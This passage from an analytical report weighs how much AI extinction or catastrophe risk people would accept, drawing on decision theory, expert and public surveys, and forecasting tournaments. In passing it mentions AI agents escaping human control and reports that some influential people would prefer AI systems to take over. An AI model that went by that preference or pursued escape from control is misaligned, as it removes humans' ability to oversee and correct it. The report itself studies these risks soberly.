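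The same arithmetic would favour a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people at once and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would reject that plan, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters. Commenters discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected that a count of life-years leaves out people's desire for their children to be happy and for the world not to end.

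The statistician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that politicians will take it literally. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says an overall judgement would need to include other factors.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. On this reasoning, a chief executive who hopes to live for centuries has a personal reason to release a model sooner than would be rational for humanity.

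### Whose risk attitude should the analyst use?

The economist John Harsanyi thought society's choices should reflect the attitudes of the people in it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he assumed that individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The shape of each person's utility function already reflects their caution, and the analyst adds no further caution to the sum.

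Suppose a population has three equally large groups, with relative risk aversion of 1, 2 and 3, and everyone has a utility of 6 today. After a tenfold rise in consumption, average utility would be about 7.23, so Harsanyi's method with equal weights gives a limit of 17%. If people voted on the limit instead, the median vote would be 13%. Harsanyi's limit is higher because the least risk-averse group would gain the most utility from the extra consumption. The result also depends on giving everyone the same utility today, which is a value judgement.

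Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which is not the case for AI. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that no method can combine people's probabilities and utilities separately and always respect their unanimous preferences, unless it always uses one person's probabilities. An analyst who uses the experts' estimates for everyone, as the analytical view suggests, may therefore overrule a choice that every member of the public would make.

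Another problem is that adding up individual utilities treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people. Jones says many people instinctively see the two as different, and that treating them differently could lead to stricter limits.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk weighting allows more caution than Harsanyi's method. If people weight the chance of survival by its square, as in the earlier coin flip, they should accept the gamble when (1 − d)²U(new) is greater than U(now). For the tenfold rise in consumption, this weighting roughly halves the limits, from 28%, 13% and 8% to 15%, 7% and 4%.

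In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that someone who chooses for another person without knowing that person's risk attitude should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a guardian investing an unconscious patient's savings shouldn't assume that the patient would accept a risky start-up, even though many people would put some of their own money into one. A developer or official deciding for billions of strangers is in a similar position, which supports a limit nearer 4% than 28%.

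The result depends heavily on which weightings count as reasonable. With a relative risk aversion of 3, weighting survival by the tenth power of its probability would lower the limit from 4% to 0.8%. But someone who used that weighting and valued every dollar equally would pay only about 10 cents for a coin flip that pays $100, which hardly anyone would call reasonable. The line must fall somewhere between the weighting that gives 4% and the one that gives 0.8%, but the theory doesn't determine where.

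Defenders of expected utility reply that a person who follows it will usually do better over many separate gambles, because good and bad luck even out. This is a good argument for an insurer with a million customers, but a poor one when the risk is extinction, because there would be no later gambles to offset the loss.

A more serious objection is that refusing a release may also be dangerous. If a careless rival would release a similar model next month, or if a disease the model might help treat is already killing millions, it is unclear which option a cautious person should prefer. In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), Richard Pettigrew argues that a sufficiently risk-averse morality that counts the whole future could even favour hastening extinction, because the worst possible futures contain so much suffering.

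Buchak's rule is also harder to apply to a whole population than to one patient. A guardian who learns that the patient likes risk can choose riskier investments. But a single decision about releasing a model has to cover both a dying person who may want it released today and a healthy neighbour who may want it held back.

An analyst who can't settle these questions can still calculate the limit for each attitude and let a legislature choose. For the tenfold rise in consumption, the limits calculated here for a person of average consumption range from 0.8% to 28%. An AI system with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction would pass under all of them, and one with a 40% chance would pass under none. A legislature that gave great weight to future generations might reject both systems.

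## What developers, officials and the public expect from AI

Jones and Bostrom assume in their calculations that everyone agrees on the chance of disaster and the benefit, but real groups disagree about both. In surveys since 2022, AI specialists have usually expected much more benefit from AI than the public has, although the two groups worry about many of the same harms. There is much less evidence about the executives who approve releases now and the officials who might approve them in future.

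### Researchers and the British public

From 20 June to 22 July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers around the world about their views on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. The team took several questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public so that they could compare researchers' answers with the public's.

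Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public. Much of this gap seems to come from different views of the benefits. Among the public, 36% did not believe that AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

The public and the researchers agreed more about harms. From a list of ways AI could make life worse, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among the researchers.

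People who have the same attitude to risk and agree about AI's harms can still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its risks, because they expect different benefits. Suppose two such people both expect AI to do £100 of harm a year to the average household. If one expects £300 of benefits and the other expects £50, the first will say that the benefits outweigh the risks and the second will say the opposite.

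But a shared list of harms is weak evidence of a shared risk estimate, since someone who ticks "cybercrime" could mean stolen passwords or a national blackout. The comparison is also between researchers from 92 countries in 2024 and the public of one country in 2023, although the team found no substantial differences when they checked the UK-based researchers separately.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and sorted 3,718 written answers into topics. Malicious use was the most common at 11%, followed by other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%). Only 3% named an existential risk such as human extinction, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. The team uses the 3% figure to counter the prominence of extinction in public debate.

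For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave a probability of at least 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain they are. That is a good reason to distrust the exact probabilities, but the 3% figure still doesn't measure how many researchers think extinction is a serious possibility, because someone can put the chance at 10% and worry most about a harm that is already happening.

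Researchers' fears also varied with how capable they expected AI to become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can, was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Yet they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, perhaps because they expected greater benefits from it.

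### Optimists who see the risks

American surveys show an even larger difference in optimism. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts in the same year. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In daily life, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public, while 15% of the experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. But both groups worried that regulation would fall short.

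"More excited than concerned" describes a balance, so it doesn't show whether an expert thinks the risks are small or merely thinks the benefits are larger. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard separated these possibilities in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

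| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, and scientists were about twice as likely as the public to hold this view. Overlooking the dangers therefore can't explain why many scientists are optimistic. A larger benefit raises the limit p*, so an ambivalent scientist might approve a model that a sceptical citizen would refuse, even if they agreed about how dangerous it was.

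Experts are not always more optimistic about AI than the public. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked a representative sample of US adults and a large group of technology experts about AI's effects by 2040. The experts were more likely to expect a negative effect on privacy (79% against 66%), politics and elections (67% against 51%) and inequality of wealth (70% against 37%). The public was more worried about employment opportunities (55% against 43%). The centre calls its canvassing of experts non-scientific, so the expert percentages may not hold for technology experts in general. Still, the contrast with Pew's results suggests that findings about expert opinion depend heavily on which experts a survey reaches and which effects it asks about.

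### How much weight each group gives to risk

Two groups that saw the same risks and benefits could still reach different verdicts if they weighed them differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to measure those weights in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They compared 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71, which included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how much personal risk it carried, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

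The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Academic experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Personal risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, though even they gave the scenarios a slightly negative value on average.

Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how a person's overall verdict changes when their rating of either risk or benefit rises and the other stays fixed. A 10-point rise in perceived risk lowered the verdict by about 2 points among experts and 3.6 points among the public. A 10-point rise in perceived benefit raised it by about 6.2 points among experts and 7 points among the public. Benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public.

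The study's figures suggest that the 16-point gap between the public's and the experts' average verdicts comes almost entirely from how risky and useful each group thought the scenarios were, rather than from how they combined those judgements. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives an overall value of about −20, almost exactly the public's actual verdict. Putting the experts' average ratings into the public's equation gives about zero, close to the experts' actual −4. The experts did give risk less weight than the public did, but they also started from a lower baseline. When risk and benefit are both rated neutral, the experts' equation gives a verdict of −10 and the public's gives about −4. These two differences roughly cancel out at the public's average ratings.

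The calculation uses averages from a small group of experts, and its ratings measure perceived risk rather than estimates of risk. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, and this correlation was stronger (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). Some of them may have rated AI badly on both scales because they disliked it. A general dislike of AI would then appear in this study as a belief about its risks and benefits.

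The public and the experts broadly agreed about which scenarios were more likely than others (a correlation of 0.73). But the public rated "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as more likely than the experts did. The experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would improve people's health, but also that it would favour certain groups of people.

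In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper on the public sample, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found that perceived risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the variation in value between the 71 scenarios, while expected likelihood had no significant relation to value. This doesn't necessarily support Sunstein's worry about probability neglect. When asking about value, the researchers told people to assume that the scenario had come true, so anyone who followed that instruction had good reason to ignore its probability.

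### How likely and how bad

An earlier survey asked about likelihood and severity separately, which makes it easier to tell where the groups differ. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues questioned 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters in October 2023. The experts had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause each of 18 dangers within "the next decade or two", including a stock-market crash, a biological attack by terrorists and human extinction. They then rated each danger's impact on a slider from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

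Voters gave higher ratings on both questions, and in the team's statistical model the gap was about twice as large for impact as for likelihood. Proof that an attack was less likely than voters thought would therefore remove only part of the disagreement. But the impact slider had no units, such as deaths or dollars, so some of the gap may come from different ideas of what "major" or "catastrophic" means.

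Experts and voters ranked the dangers similarly. Both groups thought that extinction and the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would be far worse. More than half of each group wanted international bodies and treaties to manage most of the risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose companies.

Newer estimates from specialists are alarming, but they depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the rest of the panel wrote, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

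The experts considered 24 types of risk over the five years to 2030, each rating only those they knew about. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%. The panel agreed with Amodei that the risk depends heavily on what people do about it, but still expected the remaining risk to be far more than "very small".

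In this study an outcome could be catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or led to, for example, a global loss of privacy. A 21% chance of catastrophe therefore includes outcomes that kill fewer than a million people. Saeri and colleagues say that forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The 18 probabilities also can't be added together, because one disaster might fall under several headings.

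The panel's members were specialists in AI risk, and people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Someone who would accept at most a 1% risk would take the gamble only if they relied on the superforecasters' estimate. A good record on short-term questions is limited evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened, so neither number deserves much confidence.

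For nearly every risk, the panel also rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and placed most of the responsibility for addressing it on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated the developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. These ratings are consistent with the description of frontier AI as an imposed risk, and with the objection that developers bear too little of the harm they might cause.

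### Officials in American local government

Surveys of officials are harder to find than surveys of experts, and the most detailed one in this report covers local officials, who have little power over frontier AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

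Across both surveys, most officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050, and 53% expected harm to American democracy. Most (62%) also thought AI would help innovation. In their own communities, 48% expected job losses and 17% expected job gains. Like the public, officials worried mostly about familiar social harms, and many also saw substantial benefits.

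Officials' views changed quickly. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% over the same period. ChatGPT may have contributed to both changes, but Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. The results are consistent with officials raising their risk estimates and then changing their policy preferences in response, but two surveys a year apart can't show that one change caused the other.

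Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about AI's risks and benefits, but they differed much more on whether government should regulate it. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted regulation. Expectations about AI therefore don't fully explain people's views on regulating it. Republicans might tolerate more risk, but they might equally have less faith in government as a remedy.

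About half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their job, while 30% felt well enough informed. More than half thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions within the next few years. None held state or federal office, so their answers are weak evidence about the legislators who write laws on frontier AI, and even weaker evidence about the technical staff an approval agency would employ.

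### Who is missing from the samples

Most of the expert surveys had low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They emailed 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues contacted 8,000 experts and recruited 120, or 1.5%, despite offering each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work. Saeri and colleagues recruited 20% of the experts whose invitations they could track.

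A low response rate doesn't bias a survey's results if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but nobody can check that from the answers alone. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9% of the researchers who answered thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. If the true figure among everyone else they invited was 20%, the overall figure would be about 19.5%, more than twice the published one. The published figure could also be too high, if worried researchers were more likely to take part.

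| Survey | Fieldwork | Specialists or officials | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | Spring 2022; May–June 2023 | 524 and 504 US local officials | None |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | October 2023 | 120 AI experts | 400 US voters |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | UK public, 2023 |
| Pew Research Center | 2024 | 1,013 AI experts | 5,410 US adults |
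| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 AI risk experts | None |

Frontier developers barely appear in these samples. Of the researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector. Brauner and colleagues surveyed only academics. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, about 45% of those who gave their type of employer worked at universities, 5% (12 people) in government and 4% (9 people) at frontier AI companies. The study reports the panel's answers only in aggregate, and the last two groups are too small for a comparison between them to mean much. The "sectors" it ranks are the industries most exposed to AI's risks, such as information, finance and national security.

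The best available clue about industry is O'Donovan and colleagues' finding that researchers at firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also somewhat more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), so they did not simply take their employers' side. But "firms" here includes any company that employs AI researchers, not only frontier developers.

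All of this fieldwork also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the release of Astra. Researchers who named misinformation as their greatest worry in 2024 were thinking about much weaker systems. They may since have come to think AI agents are more likely to escape control, or become more hopeful because Astra helps find software flaws. The local officials answered even earlier, in 2023, and their views on AI changed so much in a single year that those answers are a poor guide to what they or any other officials would say now.

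## How much risk each group says it would accept

To measure how much AI risk people would tolerate, a survey has to state both a benefit and a probability of disaster, not just ask what people expect from AI. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), an Australian survey from 2025, came closer to this than any of the American polls.

### What Australians would trade

The survey had 933 adult respondents. Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the results, and the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report behind them to 26 November 2025. Three of the results concern tolerance:

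- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even 50-year delays had majority support.
- Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The last question is the best measure of p*, the highest chance of disaster a person would accept, because it states both the chance and the benefit. For the half who refused, p* for that benefit is below 1%. It is at least 1% for those who would accept, but could be much higher, such as 50%.

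Refusing a 1% risk is very cautious by the standards of Bostrom's life-expectancy model. In that model, a risk-neutral person with 40 years left would accept up to a 33% chance of death for 20 more years, and someone with a relative risk aversion of 0.9 over years of life would still accept about 4%. The Australians who refused were probably not thinking only of their own lifespans. Some may have worried about their children or objected to risking other people's lives. Others may not have believed that AI would solve climate change, so the trade they rejected was worse than the one they were offered.

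The question about delay requires respondents to judge for themselves what would be lost by waiting. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. Cutting its chance by 4.5 percentage points then saves 36 million lives on average. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die in ten years, so the delay saves lives overall unless advanced AI would have prevented more than about 6% of those deaths. Someone who expects AI to cure most cancers might therefore oppose the delay, while someone with the same risk tolerance who expects only better chatbots would support it.

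Distrust probably affected the answers too. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Asked what stopped people using AI, 57% mentioned privacy and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make it. About nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protections would increase their trust. A respondent who thinks a company will cut corners has a reason to demand a high standard from it, even if they would accept a fair amount of risk from a company they trusted.

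### Testing the claim about airline safety

Noetel says that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard Australians expect, and 30,000 times riskier if AI experts are right. He compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day. For aviation, he uses a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. For AI, he cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

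His article doesn't show the conversion between the two, but the forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament nearly reproduce both multiples. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. For the superforecasters, the calculation could go as follows.

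1. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is about 30 million expected deaths.
2. They put the chance of catastrophe at 2.13%, which includes extinction. The remaining 1.75%, multiplied by 800 million deaths, adds 14 million.
3. The total is about 44 million expected deaths, or 592,000 a year over 75 years.
4. Dividing by 150 flight deaths a year gives about 3,950.

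Applying the same steps to the experts' forecasts, 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, gives about 27,700. The arithmetic behind the claim therefore seems sound, but the result depends heavily on which forecasters and dates are chosen.

| Forecasters and period | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of flight deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, to 2100 | 4.2 million | 27,700 |
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 592,000 | 3,950 |
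| Superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts, to 2100 | 279,000 | 1,860 |
| Experts, to 2030 | 530,000 | 3,500 |
| Superforecasters, to 2030 | 10,900 | 73 |

Noetel describes the 4,000-fold figure as the risk that Australians "currently face". That is wrong according to the superforecasters' forecasts, since they expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2030. For the years before then, the multiple is about 70. But they submitted their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and may well give a higher figure today. The Delphi panel's newer estimates can't replace theirs in this calculation, because the panel also counted some purely economic losses as catastrophes.

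The multiple also depends on how often a person flies. Spread over the world's population, 592,000 deaths a year gives each person about a 1 in 13,500 chance of dying each year. Someone who takes 20 flights a year has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of dying in a crash that year, so for them AI would be about 110 times as dangerous as flying. For someone who takes one flight every two years, it would be more than 4,000 times as dangerous.

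The Dreamliner comparison is also misleading because it is based on average deaths. Five crashes a day would certainly kill people every day, whereas the superforecasters' numbers imply a 98% chance that no AI catastrophe happens this century. Many people wouldn't consider the two equivalent, even if the averages were the same. Under a rule like the Dutch nuclear one, which is much stricter about larger accidents, AI would look even worse than Noetel claims.

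The weakest step is inferring a numerical risk limit from the 94% who expected aviation-level safety. Few people know the death rate per flight, and someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may mean only that it should be very safe, or that strict inspectors should check it. Respondents' other answers also make a literal reading hard to accept. If the half who didn't refuse the 1% gamble would accept it, then at least 44% of the sample both expected aviation-level safety and would take a 1% risk of catastrophe. If that catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity some time before 2100, the risk would be more than 700 times the aviation figure. Their answers could still be consistent, because the gamble offered an enormous benefit and the aviation question, as Noetel reports it, offered none.

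The forecasts imply that AI is 70 to 28,000 times as dangerous as flying. But they don't show that Australians would accept only 1/4,000 of the risk they now face, because a limit on risk means little without a stated benefit.

Aviation also has more than one standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by their measured failure rates, cites a limit of one in a billion that came from expert consensus, not a poll. It notes that for some new uses of AI, such as emergency response and deciding which patients to treat first, society has no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one. The proposal leaves that number to structured public deliberation, which a survey question about aircraft answered in a minute does not provide.

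### How the question changes the answer

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public how likely human extinction is by 2100, the median answer was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Other people answered in odds and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

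Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about whether the odds format or the examples had caused the drop. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. The respondents were estimating risk, but questions about how much risk people would accept have the same weakness. If a survey offers 1% as the smallest risk, people who would accept only 1 in 10,000 cannot give that answer.

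*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies such as "5 in 10,000" for chances below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. It warns against comparing odds with different denominators, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. As a remedy, it suggests giving the same chance in more than one format.

People also find it hard to tell small probabilities apart, as the chemical plant experiment showed. Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, but perhaps nearly as many would have refused 0.01%. Researchers could check by asking randomly chosen groups within the sample about different percentages. If 50% refused at 1% and 48% at 0.01%, the question would be measuring opposition to the whole idea, so it would be a mistake to read 1% as anybody's limit.

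Majority support for 50-year delays raises a similar doubt. Anyone over 40 who supports such a delay is probably giving up all the benefits of advanced AI in their lifetime. Some people would make that sacrifice for their grandchildren, but others may have heard only that a delay would make AI safer and paid little attention to its length.

A poll that offers only two options can also find a large majority for strict regulation among people whose most popular choice would be a compromise. The Australian researchers made people choose whether they worried more about the government regulating AI too little or too much, and 74% chose too little. Asked whether the government should put managing risks or driving innovation first, 72% chose managing risks. A poll by Minderoo (2026), an Australian philanthropic foundation, included a middle option, and the most popular choice was regulation that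 balanced safety with innovation. With that option removed, 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones.

Survey respondents also don't have to live with their answers. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became much more cautious when real cash prizes were multiplied by 20 or more, but raising hypothetical prizes made little difference. This suggests that surveys understate how cautious people would be about a real gamble with high stakes. On the other hand, people often exaggerate the sacrifices they would make. In a 2001 review of valuation experiments, John List and Craig Gallet found that people said they would pay about three times as much for things as they actually paid. Support for a ten-year delay might shrink if it meant ten more years without a treatment that the respondent needed. There is no good way to tell which effect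 is larger for AI.

Finally, an unusual sample can affect results more than any real difference between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event about AI at Harvard University. Before the event, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power at between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw slightly different wording, so the gap is weak evidence of how researchers differ from ordinary citizens.

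### What people who build AI say

There is no equivalent of the 1% gamble for AI researchers. The closest is a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), while 23% put AGI first.

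This is evidence that most of these researchers would accept only limited risk to get AGI. It doesn't show how much, because each of them could decide what "acceptable" meant. The 77% could include both a researcher whose p* is 10% and one whose p* is 0.001%. Many of the 77% may also have thought they were giving up little, since 76% of respondents considered it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

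The journalist Jasmine Sun held hour-long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier laboratories, and described them to Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. Most of the people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many workers within a few years, and some researchers see a chance that it will kill everyone. Sun found several motives for building it anyway, including optimism about what AI will do for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming whatever any one person does, and a wish to escape a possible "permanent underclass" by getting rich first.

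Each of these motives is separate from a liking for risk. Optimists expect a larger benefit, so they would accept a larger risk. People who think AI is inevitable believe their own work adds little to the total risk. Those who want financial security are weighing a private gain that the public doesn't share. All three groups could be more cautious than the average citizen when choosing between a gamble and a sure sum of money.

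Sun also met influential people who were indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or who would prefer AI systems to take over. She doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories. But anyone who holds it wouldn't count even a high chance of humans losing control against a release, because they don't regard that outcome as a harm.

Her account is limited as evidence because some of her subjects were friends or acquaintances and she gives no numbers. She also says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, so researchers may hide their worries in public. That makes private conversations more informative than conference speeches, but readers have to trust her summary of them.

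Sun thinks people outside the industry value the promised benefits less than developers assume. She says they have heard AI companies talk about curing diseases and want to know where the cures are, and that many people don't want to live forever. If she is right, some of the Australians who refused the 1% gamble may have placed little value on the extra 20 years.

Company heads have given numbers more freely than their staff, but most of these are estimates of how likely a disaster is, not of how much risk they would accept. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That estimate covers the whole future of AI and does not mean he accepts a 25% risk. He believes that other companies and countries would build advanced AI without Anthropic, and his recent essays call for the risk to be "very small".

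Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has come closer to saying how much risk he would accept. At a conference in March 2024, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% to 20% and said that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. If he meant this literally, he would accept a risk at least ten times as large as the one that half of the Australians refused. But he was speaking off the cuff about a technology that he expected to arrive anyway and had no choice to stop, so his answer is closer to optimism about the outcome than to consent to the risk.

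Employees of these companies often want more caution. In July 2026, many employees of AI companies called for more restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei gave an essay almost the same title two months later. The letter is firmer evidence of dissent than the anonymous accounts that Mills collected, because its signatories acted openly. But it doesn't show how typical they are of their colleagues, or whether they have a lower p* than their employers or a higher estimate of p, since either would be a reason to sign.

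### Entrepreneurs, politicians and civil servants

There is very little direct evidence on these groups' risk attitudes, and experiments only partly support the stereotypes of the founder who bets everything and the official who never takes a chance.

Martin Koudstaal, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (2016), an experiment with 2,288 people. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less risk averse than the others did. But when they chose between gambles for real money, they were no less averse to risk or ambiguity. They differed only in having weaker *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

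Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee found a similar result in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (2013), which compared 700 chief executives from the Yangtze delta in China with 200 other people. The executives were no more willing than the others to gamble, whether the odds were known or unknown. But they were more willing to take risks that depended on other people, such as entering a competition or trusting a stranger. With groups of this size, the researchers would usually have detected a difference in risk attitude of a quarter of a standard deviation. Even with a difference that large, a randomly chosen executive would be bolder than a randomly chosen member of the other group only about 57% of the time.

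However, a 2001 meta-analysis by Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth concluded that entrepreneurs take more risks than managers, especially entrepreneurs who want their companies to grow fast. Of these groups, the heads of frontier developers most resemble the entrepreneurs seeking fast growth.

Moritz Heß and colleagues found in *Are Political Representatives More Risk-Loving Than the Electorate?* (2018) that German federal and state legislators rated their own willingness to take risks higher than members of the public rated theirs. Entrepreneurs also described themselves as bold, but their self-ratings were a poor guide to their choices, and politicians' self-ratings may be no better.

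Experiments on politicians' actual choices have mostly tested *framing*, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. The standard test, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), involves a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original experiment, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as 400 people dying, 22% chose it.

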